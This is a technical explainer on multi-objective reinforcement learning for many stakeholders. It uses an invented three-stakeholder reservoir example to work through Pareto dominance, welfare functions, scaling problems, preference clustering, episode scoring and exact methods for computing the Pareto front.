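# Multi-objective reinforcement learning without scalarization for many stakeholders

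## The problem and the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error how to act. Engineers use it for problems that require a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, such as steering a robot or releasing water from a dam. In the standard version, a single number measures how well the system is doing. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces that number with a list that has one entry for each thing someone cares about. When the entries belong to different people, the list shows who gains and who loses from the system's behaviour, and somebody has to decide how much gain for one person justifies a loss for another.

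Lake management is a real problem with many stakeholders. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes operators who control a lake through dam gates at its outlet. Farmers downstream want the operators to store water through winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season. People on the shore want the level to stay within a certain range, because a fuller lake floods more easily. The operators also have to consider hydropower, navigation and flood protection further down the river.

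### Policy, reward and return

The learning system, called the agent, interacts with its environment in a repeated series of steps (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The agent observes the current state, takes an action, and then observes the next state and a reward, a number that measures how well that step went. For a dam, the state might be the lake level and the date, the action a gate setting, and the reward the amount of water that reached the fields that day.

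A policy is a rule that gives the system's action in each state, or the probability of each possible action. The return is the total reward the system collects over time. Designers often discount it by multiplying each reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. Because rainfall and other chance events affect the return, the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average over everything that might happen. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the system's goal as choosing the policy that maximizes expected return.

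The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, starting conditions, a discount factor and a reward function. With one reward function, every policy gets one number, so any policy is better than, worse than or equal to any other, and "the best policy" has a clear meaning.

### One reward per stakeholder

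A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) changes one component of that model. Each step now yields a list of $d$ rewards, with $d$ at least 2. A policy $\pi$ accordingly has a value vector, the list of its expected returns:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = (V_1^{\pi}, \dots, V_d^{\pi}), \qquad V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \dots \right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward on objective $i$ at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that might happen while the system follows $\pi$.

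The entries can stand for anything, such as speed and safety. When many parties are involved, the simplest arrangement gives each stakeholder one entry. A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests the system's behaviour affects and who has a say in its design or is represented in it by a measure. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement as a way to make AI systems accountable to a varied public. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) starts from the same model, in which everyone shares the states, actions and transition probabilities, and only the reward functions differ.

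In an invented example, a reservoir has three stakeholders: farmers below the dam, a town, and fishers who work the lake. Each season the operator runs one of five release plans. Each plan is a policy because it fixes the gate setting for every lake level and date. The expected returns are as follows.

| Plan | Farmers | Town | Fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 |
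| S | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| T | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The farmers' entries might be measured in tonnes of grain per field, and the town's in weeks without water restrictions. So far, we have no rate for converting between the two.

Some comparisons are easy all the same. S gives every stakeholder more than T does, so nobody has a reason to prefer T. In the field's terms S dominates T. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

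$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for some } i$$

A policy is undominated, or Pareto-optimal, if no other available policy dominates it. If these five plans are the only ones available, P, Q, R and S are undominated. For example, P is better than R for the farmers but worse for the town, and S is better than R for the fishers but worse for the farmers and the town. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors of all undominated policies, which here are the first four rows of the table.

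Dominance discards T but does not rank the remaining options. It gives a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. People also decline to rank such pairs, so the missing rankings are not necessarily a defect of the method. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study systems that learn from human comparisons, and they let the human judge answer that two behaviours are incomparable. Common practice is to attribute such answers to irrationality and discard them. Drago and colleagues keep them because they show where the objectives conflict.

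### Turning several returns into one number

Scalarization converts each policy's value vector into a single number, which restores a full ranking of the policies. The most familiar form is the weighted sum $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2 + \dots + w_dV_d$, with positive weights. According to *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), algorithm designers usually scalarize the reward itself, for instance with a weighted sum, which turns the MOMDP into an ordinary single-reward problem.

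A weighted sum is technically convenient because it can be applied to the rewards at each step and still give the same result as applying it to the total return. Suppose a two-day plan gives two stakeholders rewards of (4, 0) on the first day and (0, 4) on the second, for a total return of (4, 4). Adding the entries gives 8 whether we do it day by day (4 + 4) or on the total. Multiplying them gives 0 day by day (0 + 0) but 16 on the total. Standard algorithms work with rewards that add up over time, so an engineer can merge rewards step by step with a weighted sum but not with a product. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a non-linear formula has to be applied to the accumulated returns, which complicates the algorithms.

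Engineers often build the single reward by hand. In a reservoir example from Hayes and colleagues, the engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a bonus for power output and a deduction for every time step in which irrigation falls short. The engineer then trains the system, checks its behaviour, and adjusts the numbers and retrains until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this search is partly blind, because the engineer sees only the policies that the trial numbers happen to produce, and doubling the reward for power need not double the power. The engineer also has to guess at trade-offs that a government ought to make.

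Their evidence that something gets lost comes from two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. In 2012, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues trained a controller on a single reward that covered both aims, with acceptable results. A year later, Brys and colleagues tried several ways of combining the aims and found policies that beat the earlier ones. One clutch is weak evidence for a general claim, but it shows that a better policy can go unnoticed when the results are already acceptable.

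Merged rewards also make behaviour harder to explain. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a household robot breaks a vase. With a single score, the owner could learn only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451 points. If the rewards were kept separate, the owner could see that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and could then dispute either that estimate or the priority given to avoiding the dog.

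Weighted sums still work when every objective is a quantity of goods that people trade on an open market, because prices supply the weights. For the reservoir, no market sets an exchange rate between the town's dry weeks and the fishers' catch.

A welfare function is a scalarization that scores a value vector on behalf of a group. The three standard ones are utilitarian welfare, which is the sum of the entries; Nash welfare, which is their product; and egalitarian welfare, which is the smallest entry, the value for whoever does worst. They give completely different results for the reservoir.

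| Plan | Sum | Product | Smallest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (10, 1, 4) | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Q (1, 9, 4) | 14 | 36 | 1 |
| R (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 64 | 4 |
| S (3, 3, 8) | 14 | 72 | 3 |
| T (2, 2, 7) | 11 | 28 | 2 |
| Choice | P | S | R |

Maximizing the sum selects P because the farmers' 10 outweighs the town's 1. The product penalizes uneven plans more than the sum does, since doubling a small entry raises it as much as doubling a large one, and maximizing it selects S. Maximizing the smallest entry selects R because the worst-off stakeholder gets 4 under R and 3 under S. This rule ignores the fishers' extra 4 units under S.

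Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, treat the three as members of one family, the generalized $p$-means. For $N$ stakeholders with positive returns $x_i$, the score is

$$f(\mathbf{x}, p) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average, which ranks plans exactly as the sum does. At $p = 0$ it is the $N$-th root of the product, and at $p = -\infty$ it is the smallest entry. Lowering $p$ gives more weight to those who have least. For the reservoir, P ranks first when $p$ is above roughly two thirds, S ranks first from there down to about −0.4, and R ranks first below that. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in $p$ can produce very different policies, and the table of returns gives no reason to prefer one value of $p$ over another.

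### Why the units matter

The option with the highest sum can depend on the units in which each stakeholder's return is measured. Suppose the town starts reporting its return in half-weeks without restrictions. Every town entry doubles, although nothing about the reservoir has changed. P now scores 16, Q 23, R 16, S 17 and T 13, so the highest sum moves from P to Q. Q overtakes P as soon as the town's numbers grow by more than an eighth. If instead the fishers' numbers double and the town's stay as they were, S wins with 22. Changing a stakeholder's units has the same effect as changing its weight, so even an unweighted sum includes a decision about weights.

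Observing people's behavior does not provide enough information to find the right units for their rewards. Alamdari and colleagues consider rewards that engineers infer in this way. If all of the farmers' rewards doubled, or rose by the same constant, the farmers' best policy would stay the same, and so would their behavior. Observers therefore cannot tell the original rewards from the rescaled ones, yet maximizing the sum of everyone's rewards may lead to a different policy in each case.

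Asking the town about gambles cannot determine the scale of its returns. Suppose the town is indifferent between plan R and a lottery that gives plan Q with probability 3/8 and plan P otherwise. This fits returns of 1 for P, 4 for R and 9 for Q, since 9 × 3/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 4. It fits the doubled returns equally well, since 18 × 3/8 + 2 × 5/8 = 8. The lottery shows how large the step from P to R is compared with the step from P to Q, but only for the town. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that even unlimited data on someone's choices between lotteries cannot determine the scale of the reward.

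One apparent way round this is to use people's mistakes. In a common model of human comparisons, people choose the worse option more often when the two are close in value, so error rates carry information about the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues show that under this model the data reveal more than a ranking, but they stress that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the assumed noise. The model also multiplies the reward by a number for how consistent the person is, so doubling a person's rewards and halving their consistency would leave the frequencies of their answers unchanged. The analyst therefore has to assume a person's consistency to fix the scale of their rewards, and has to make an assumption about both people's consistency to compare them this way.

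Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sorts welfare rules by the comparisons they require. Maximizing the sum requires that a one-unit gain mean the same for everyone. Maximizing the smallest entry requires comparable levels, so that "the town is worse off than the fishers" makes sense. In the reservoir example, halving the fishers' values changes the choice under the smallest-entry rule from R to S.

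The product avoids the problem of units, because doubling one stakeholder's entries doubles every plan's product and doesn't change their order. However, the order does depend on where zero lies. Adding 5 to each of the farmers' returns makes the product 216 for Q and 192 for S, so Q wins.

A designer could put all stakeholders on a common scale, with 0 for each one's worst plan and 1 for their best, and choose the plan with the highest sum. That plan is S, with about 1.47 against 1 for both P and Q. This method assumes that going from worst to best matters equally to everyone. The standard objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar would count as equally well off when each gets their wish, and it is far from obvious that this is fair. Rescaling may be a reasonable policy, but it relies on a judgement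 about people that the designer adds to the data.

Dominance requires none of these judgements. Multiplying one stakeholder's column by any positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves every comparison within that column unchanged, so S still dominates T and the same four plans remain. This is a good practical reason to keep the returns separate during the technical work, even though someone must still choose one plan at the end.

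The work then has five steps. The first is to decide who the stakeholders are and give each a reward. The second is to compute the undominated policies if a model of the environment exists, or learn them by trial and error if it doesn't. The third is to restrict this set, for instance by guaranteeing each stakeholder a minimum return or by ranking the objectives in strict order. The fourth is to choose one of the remaining policies, perhaps by a vote. The last is to check the choice by working out which weights on the farmers, the town and the fishers would have led to the same plan.

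## Deciding whose interests are measured and how a policy is scored

In the reservoir example, plan S dominates plan T because the farmers, the town and the fishers all get more under S. Suppose a downstream village that lives off a wetland would get 6 under T and 1 under S. With a fourth column for the village, S no longer dominates T, so T remains an option. If the designer leaves the column out, T is eliminated at the first comparison, and no rule for choosing fairly among the remaining plans can bring it back. The designer makes several decisions like this before any training, and each one weighs people against each other.

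### One objective per stakeholder, or shared objectives

Vamplew and colleagues distinguish four designs. A value-pluralistic system has a separate reward for each thing people care about, such as safety, cost or access. In a steerable system, users can change the trade-off between the rewards after training. A jury-pluralistic system has one reward per stakeholder and a welfare function that combines them. In a fully pluralistic system, the rewards represent shared objectives, each stakeholder $i$ has a personal utility function $u_i$ that scores the value vector, and a group function combines those utilities. In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no existing fully pluralistic system.

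For the group function they suggest a generalised Gini function, which sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

$$W(\mathbf{V}) = w_1 u_{(1)}(\mathbf{V}) + w_2 u_{(2)}(\mathbf{V}) + \dots + w_n u_{(n)}(\mathbf{V}), \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n$$

With weights of 3, 2 and 1 in the reservoir example and one objective per stakeholder, R wins with 24, ahead of S with 23, P with 21 and Q with 20. The result changes if the columns are instead shared objectives (harvest, town water supply and fish catch) and the farmers, who drink the town's water, care equally about harvest and supply. Their utility under Q then rises from 1 to 5, the average of 1 and 9. Q now wins with 31, while the scores of R and S stay the same and P falls to 16.5.

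Whether Q should win depends on why the farmers care about the supply. If they drink the water, their interest should count. If they only think that the town deserves water, the calculation counts the town's interest twice. Learned rewards often cannot distinguish these cases. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that when people compare pairs of options, they cannot separate a personal preference from a view about the public good, or show how strong the preference is. A reviewer can at least calculate the total weight each objective receives. If the designer simply adds the three utilities, harvest gets a total weight of 0.5, supply 1.5 and fish 1.

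Giving each stakeholder a separate objective shows directly who loses. But the list then grows with the number of people, and most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives (most work considers two to four). Objectives that stakeholders share keep the list short, and when someone joins or changes their mind, designers only need to add or change a utility function. But a shared total can hide where harm occurs. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller with a single pollution objective. When a map of the results shows high pollution around a school, the designers split the objective into one for the city and one for sensitive places.

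Someone found that problem by breaking the total down by place, and a reviewer can do the same by groups of people. Kim and colleagues do this for a health programme, showing how each of three candidate policies affects different age and education brackets. It helps to include groups that the designer did not use as objectives.

### Grouping people

A separate reward for each stakeholder is rarely practical when there are thousands of them. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the typical approach is to cluster the people who give feedback, by demographics or by patterns in their answers, and fit one reward to each cluster.

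Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, group people into clusters that share one reward vector but have different weights. They assume that people nearly agree on what a value such as safety means but disagree about how much it matters. People compare pairs of recorded behaviours, both overall and on each value separately. The algorithm assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best predict that person's overall comparisons, adjusts the rewards and weights to fit all the comparisons better, and repeats. Meanwhile it trains a policy that takes the weights as an input, and people compare further behaviours seen during training.

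The tests used simulated people. In a firefighting task with two values, professionalism and saving lives above all else, 15 agents had five different weightings between them. The algorithm found four clusters in most runs, and an agent's cluster reproduced 96.8% of that agent's comparisons on average, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method. In a driving task with three values (reaching the destination, safety and comfort), 28 agents had 14 weightings between them. The algorithm used four to six clusters and reproduced 90.8% of comparisons, compared with 89.0% for the earlier method.

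These are averages over agents, so they can be high even when the clusters serve one person badly. With 15 agents, the average could be 96.8% if 14 were fitted perfectly and the last one's cluster got 48% of their comparisons wrong, which is barely better than chance. I would want to see the figure for the worst-fitted person next to the average.

In the reservoir example, averaging weights within a cluster can harm a minority. Suppose a cluster contains nine farming households that put weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on harvest, supply and fish, and one fishing household that puts 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The average weights select plan P, but under the fishing household's own weights P scores 4.3 and S scores 7.0. Fishing households would have to make up about 65% of the cluster before the average selected S. A guaranteed minimum set later for the cluster would not protect them either, because it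 does not apply to individual households. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites work in which maximising the reward of the worst-off cluster protects minority views, but this can only help a minority that has its own cluster.

The same paper warns that coarse clusters can hide differences within a group, while very fine ones leave too little data for each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues merge two clusters when their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, and move everyone to the larger one. For the reservoir, weights of (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) select P and weights of (0.36, 0.44, 0.20) select Q, so a merger could give the smaller group the other plan. That group would lose only about 5% by its own weights, so the rule is defensible if the weights are accurate.

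*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds that a single averaged objective systematically underserves minority groups, although the paper uses controlled data and clusters fixed in advance. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats dividing a feedback budget between types of people as a welfare decision in its own right, since a group that answers few questions gets a less accurate reward. A reviewer can check for both problems by comparing sample sizes and errors across groups, and by refitting the model with one more cluster to see which people change clusters.

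### Putting returns on a common scale

The scale that runs from 0 for each stakeholder's worst attainable policy to 1 for their best has this formula:

$$\tilde V_i^{\pi} = \frac{V_i^{\pi} - \min_{\pi'} V_i^{\pi'}}{\max_{\pi'} V_i^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_i^{\pi'}}$$

Alamdari and colleagues use this rescaling and drop anyone who is indifferent between all policies, since the formula would divide by zero. The rescaling doesn't affect the results of their voting methods, which depend only on how each person orders the policies. But a method that adds the rescaled returns gives a person whose returns range only from 4.00 to 4.01 as much weight as one whose livelihood is at stake.

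Scaling by the range of attainable outcomes also causes a problem, because the worst attainable policy for the town might be one that floods it. If the flood counts as −91, the town's range grows from 8 to 100, and the difference between P and Q shrinks from 1, the town's whole scale, to 0.08. The town has the most to lose in a disaster, and this scaling therefore gives it less influence than the other stakeholders over ordinary seasons.

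Adding a useless plan can change which plan wins. Among the original five plans, S wins on the rescaled sum. All five dominate a sixth plan that empties the lake in spring and gives (1, 0, 0), but adding it lowers the bottom of the scale for the town and the fishers, and P then wins with 1.61 against 1.56 for S. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, demonstrate the same effect with two people and three options, and warn that it opens the ranking to manipulation.

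*MORAL* (2022) uses a different scale, dividing each reward by the return of the policy learned from that expert's demonstrations so that large rewards don't distort what the system learns from a single question. Similarly, dividing the reservoir returns by each stakeholder's best value gives 1.63 for S, 1.61 for P and 1.60 for Q, almost a tie. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which deals with rival ethical theories instead of people, argues that a common scale may not always exist. It proposes adding up only the theories that are comparable and handling the rest separately. For the reservoir, that would mean adding two farming districts' tonnes of grain but keeping the town's weeks separate.

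Adding up stakeholders' values requires comparing gains between people, and ranking plans by the smallest value requires comparing levels. Hall and colleagues explain that if neither comparison is possible, the only rules that satisfy their basic conditions follow a single person's preferences, unless the designer fixes a benchmark outcome and multiplies together everyone's gains over it. They ask designers to publish the assumed comparisons and the parameters along with the result. A reviewer can then recompute the ranking under another scale, or add a bad plan and check whether the winner changes.

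### Scoring the average or each episode

An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a season at the reservoir. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the list of returns from one episode and $f$ a welfare function. The designer can average the returns first and then apply $f$, or apply $f$ to each episode and then average:

$$f(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{G})]$$

Researchers call the first expression scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. The two are equal for weighted sums but can differ for other functions. Suppose the operator tosses a coin each season to choose between P and Q, and every season yields exactly the returns in the table of plans. The average is (5.5, 5, 4), which dominates R's (4, 4, 4), but in every season either the farmers or the town gets only 1.

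| Plan | Smallest entry of the average | Average smallest entry per season | Product of the average | Average product per season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half P, half Q | 4 | 1 | 110 | 38 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| S | 3 | 3 | 72 | 72 |

In a starker example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but scores zero in every episode.

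The usual advice is to score a policy on its average outcome when people live through many episodes, and on the outcome of each single episode when they live through only one. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a patient, who cares about the outcome of their own treatment, not the average over all patients. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter who can offset late days with early ones if the employer is flexible, but not if each late arrival brings a fine. At the reservoir, farmers with grain stores might accept a 10 followed by a 1, but the town cannot save up weeks without restrictions to offset later weeks with them.

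The length of an episode is also a choice. If an episode covers two seasons, P followed by Q gives (11, 10, 8), which dominates the (8, 8, 8) from two seasons of R. The bad seasons still occur, but they no longer show up in the score.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that one problem can involve several timescales at once. They simulate three workers who share three toxic tasks over 30-day months. Apart from random variation, the worst task exposes the most experienced worker to 17.5 units a day and the least experienced to 56. When the system scored each month, it learned to rotate the workers and kept all three near the monthly threshold of 400. When it scored averages, it protected the two experienced workers and "sacrificed" the least experienced. A system that combined daily, monthly and long-run scores put the least experienced worker on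 the worst task even more often.

The experiment is weaker evidence for per-episode scoring than it appears. Each criterion had its own learning algorithm, and each algorithm was run three times. The paper's monthly utility formula counts a worker at the threshold as 0.5, so the rotation, which keeps all three workers near the threshold, scores about 1.5. Leaving the third worker on the worst task scores roughly 1.9 under either criterion, because the other two workers count as nearly 1 each. The schedules may therefore differ because of the algorithms rather than the criteria. Scoring each episode protects the third worker only if the welfare function also does, and a sum of utilities does not.

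Per-episode scoring also makes learning harder, because the best next action can depend on what each stakeholder has already received. A reviewer should ask how much each stakeholder's returns vary across episodes, and especially how often the same stakeholder gets the lowest return.

### Whether to allow random policies

With several objectives, a policy that acts partly at random can be strictly better than any policy that does not. Hayes and colleagues still advise designers to decide beforehand whether chance is acceptable. Patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and no operator should run a policy that might open the gates and drain the reservoir. The dam policy is objectionable because of one terrible outcome, though, and a coin toss between P and Q does not include that outcome. Whether the toss is fair to the people who lose it is a separate question.

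The decision affects which plans the stakeholders see. If the designer scores average returns and allows lotteries, an even lottery between P and Q dominates R, and R is dropped before the stakeholders meet. If the designer forbids lotteries or scores each season by its smallest entry, R stays, and under the smallest-entry rule it wins. A reviewer can find such cases by running the comparison both ways and listing the plans that appear in only one result.

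## Computing every undominated policy when the environment is known

Suppose the operator knows how each gate setting changes the lake, how likely rain is, and what every stakeholder receives at each step. The operator can then calculate the undominated policies, but the number of candidates makes this difficult. With only 8 states and 7 actions, there are $7^8$, or about 5.8 million, policies that take one fixed action in each state, and infinitely many more that act partly at random. Two exact methods avoid checking them all by using the shape of the set of value vectors that policies can reach. That shape is easiest to see if we describe a policy by how often it visits each state.

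### Describing a policy by its visits

A policy's return is a complicated function of its action probabilities. The effect of releasing more water in May depends on what the policy does in June, so the formula multiplies probabilities from different states. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the standard way round this. The occupancy measure $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$:

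$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \Pr{}_{\pi}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Each stakeholder's expected return is the number of visits times the reward per visit, added up over all states and actions:

$$V_i^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$$

This is linear in $\mu$, with no products of probabilities.

Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The entries cannot be negative, and the visits to each state $s'$ must equal the arrivals there:

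$$\sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a)$$

Here $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. Every table that meets these conditions belongs to some policy. Dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives that policy's probability of taking action $a$ in $s$.

For example, suppose a lake is either full or low and starts full, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The operator releases water when the lake is full, which leaves it low, and holds water when it is low, which fills it again. The discounted count of releases is $1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + \dots = 4/3$, and the discounted count of holds is $2/3$. These counts satisfy the conditions, since $2/3 = 0.5 \times 4/3$ and $4/3 = 1 + 0.5 \times 2/3$. If each release is worth 3 to the farmers and each hold is worth 3 to the fishers,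 the farmers' return is 4 and the fishers' return is 2.

### The shape of the attainable set

Because the conditions are linear, the occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides and finitely many corners. There is one equation per state, so a corner has at most as many positive entries as there are states. If the process can start in any state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so at a corner each has exactly one. The policy there is deterministic, meaning it takes one fixed action in each state.

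Returns are a linear function of visits, and a linear function maps a polytope to another polytope whose corners all come from corners of the original. The attainable value vectors therefore also form a convex polytope, and each of its corners is the value vector of a deterministic policy. Some deterministic policies can have value vectors in the interior.

Suppose the reservoir operator picks one of the five plans at the start of the season and keeps to it. The model then has one state, five actions and five deterministic policies. An occupancy measure lists the probability that the operator picks each plan, and the attainable set contains every weighted average of the five rows in the table. All five plans are corners of this set, but other points in it dominate R and T. For example, an equal lottery over P, Q and S gives about (4.67, 4.33, 5.33), which is better than R for all three stakeholders.

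### Every undominated policy maximises a weighted sum

If the designer allows random policies, every undominated policy maximises a weighted sum of returns for some non-negative weights (the supporting-weights theorem). Grand-Clément proves a slightly stronger version, in which all the weights are positive. Conversely, any policy that maximises a sum with positive weights is undominated, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum.

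The proof starts from an undominated value vector $\mathbf{V}$. Among all attainable vectors that give each stakeholder $i$ at least $V_i$, look for the one with the largest total. Only $\mathbf{V}$ itself qualifies, since any other such vector would dominate it. The attainable set is a polytope, so this is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear formula under linear constraints. The duality theorem for linear programs allows us to replace each minimum by a bonus $\lambda_i \ge 0$ per unit of stakeholder $i$'s return, chosen so that $\mathbf{V}$ is still optimal without the minimums:

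$$\mathbf{V} \in \arg\max_{\mathbf{V}' \text{ attainable}} \ \sum_{i} (1 + \lambda_i)\, V_i'$$

The weights are $1 + \lambda_i$, and none is below 1. For the equal lottery over P, Q and S, bonuses of 0, 1/8 and 3/16 work. Scaled to whole numbers, the resulting weights are 16, 18 and 19. Under these scaled weights, P, Q and S each score 254, while R scores 212 and T scores 201.

This limits what separate objectives can achieve. When lotteries are available and policies are scored on their average returns, a weighted sum could have selected any undominated policy that another method finds. (Finding the weights that match a chosen policy is a separate, later step.) But selecting a policy with weights can be awkward. Under (16, 18, 19) every lottery over P, Q and S ties, so the weights don't determine which one the operator should use, and a slight change in them moves the choice to a single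 plan or to a lottery over two. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same problem with weighted sums, which can reach every undominated random policy but give users poor control over which one they get.

The practical version of the theorem also requires the stakeholders to agree on how the environment works. If the farmers and the town trust different rainfall forecasts, each evaluates a policy with different transition probabilities, so a single occupancy measure no longer describes the policy for both. In a two-model example from Grand-Clément, a policy that always takes the same action gives the two parties (0, 4), while one that switches after the first step gives (0.5, 4). The second party's value stays the same because, in that party's model, choices after the first action make no difference. Policies may therefore need memory. A weighted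 sum still has a best policy, but finding it is NP-hard even with two models and equal weights, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently.

### Why deterministic policies can escape the weights

Now suppose that the operator rules out lotteries. The attainable set shrinks from a solid to five separate points, and R becomes undominated again. To select R, the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ on the farmers, the town and the fishers would have to make it score at least as well as both P and Q:

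$$4w_1 + 4w_2 + 4w_3 \ge 10w_1 + w_2 + 4w_3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_2 \ge 2w_1$$

$$4w_1 + 4w_2 + 4w_3 \ge w_1 + 9w_2 + 4w_3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_1 \ge \tfrac{5}{3}w_2$$

Non-negative weights satisfy both conditions only if $w_1 = w_2 = 0$. All the weight is then on the fishers, who get 8 from S and 4 from R, so no weights select R, although the smallest-entry rule does.

The gap matters when a system must commit to one course of action. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* tests this on vehicle paths, where averaging two good paths does not produce another good path.

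In that 2026 paper, a planner that keeps all undominated paths found 124 different trade-offs on a front of this kind in one 30-second run. That run covered the front better than 101 weighted-sum runs of 30 seconds each.

Other formulas can reach policies such as R, including Tchebycheff scalarization, which Qiu and colleagues recommend. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall from each stakeholder's best attainable return. The best returns at the reservoir are 10, 9 and 8. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 6 under R, 7 under S, 8 under P and T, and 9 under Q, so the formula selects R. Qiu and colleagues show that varying the weights covers all undominated policies, including deterministic ones, but their efficient algorithms are for random policies.

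### Searching over the weights

If lotteries are allowed, the designer can store a convex coverage set instead of the whole front. This set contains a best policy for every possible weighted sum, and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that it can be much smaller than the set of all policies that are optimal for some weights. For the reservoir, the convex coverage set is P, Q and S. Lotteries over these three policies produce the rest of the front.

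Trying evenly spaced weights is an inefficient way to find this set. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) studies a sensor that has to trade accuracy against the number of transmissions. In one setting, the same policy is best for every weight on transmissions between 108.7 and 178.1, so trying more than one weight in that range adds nothing. A coarse grid can miss a policy that is best only in a narrow range.

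Optimistic linear support chooses which weights to test as it runs. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes the procedure.

1. Put all the weight on one objective at a time and solve each resulting single-objective problem. For the reservoir this gives P, Q and S.
2. For every set of weights, consider the best score among the policies found so far. Plotted against the weights, these scores form a surface of flat pieces. Find its corner weights, the points where pieces meet and the best policy changes.
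3. Calculate an optimistic bound for each corner weight, which is the highest score that the results so far do not rule out. Test the corner weight with the largest gap between bound and current score.
4. If the solution beats the current score, add the new policy, delete the corner weights that it makes obsolete and calculate new ones. Otherwise cross that corner weight off.
5. Stop when no corner weights are left.

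After the first step at the reservoir, the operator knows that no plan gives the farmers more than 10, the town more than 9 or the fishers more than 8. The bound at each corner weight is therefore the score of an imaginary plan with values (10, 9, 8).

| Corner weights (farmers, town, fishers) | Plans that tie | Current score | Optimistic bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.47, 0.53, 0) | P, Q | 5.24 | 9.47 | 4.24 |
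| (0.30, 0.34, 0.36) | P, Q, S | 4.79 | 8.94 | 4.15 |
| (0.36, 0, 0.64) | P, S | 6.18 | 8.73 | 2.55 |
| (0, 0.40, 0.60) | Q, S | 6.00 | 8.40 | 2.40 |

The search tests the top row and finds no plan better than P and Q. That result lowers the bound in the second row from 8.94 to 6.23, so the search tests the third row next. None of the four tests finds a new plan, and the search ends after solving seven single-objective problems. If there were a sixth plan worth 5 to everyone, the test at (0.30, 0.34, 0.36) would find it, because 5 is greater than 4.79. The search would then replace that corner weight with three new ones, and the sixth plan would tie with two of the old plans at each.

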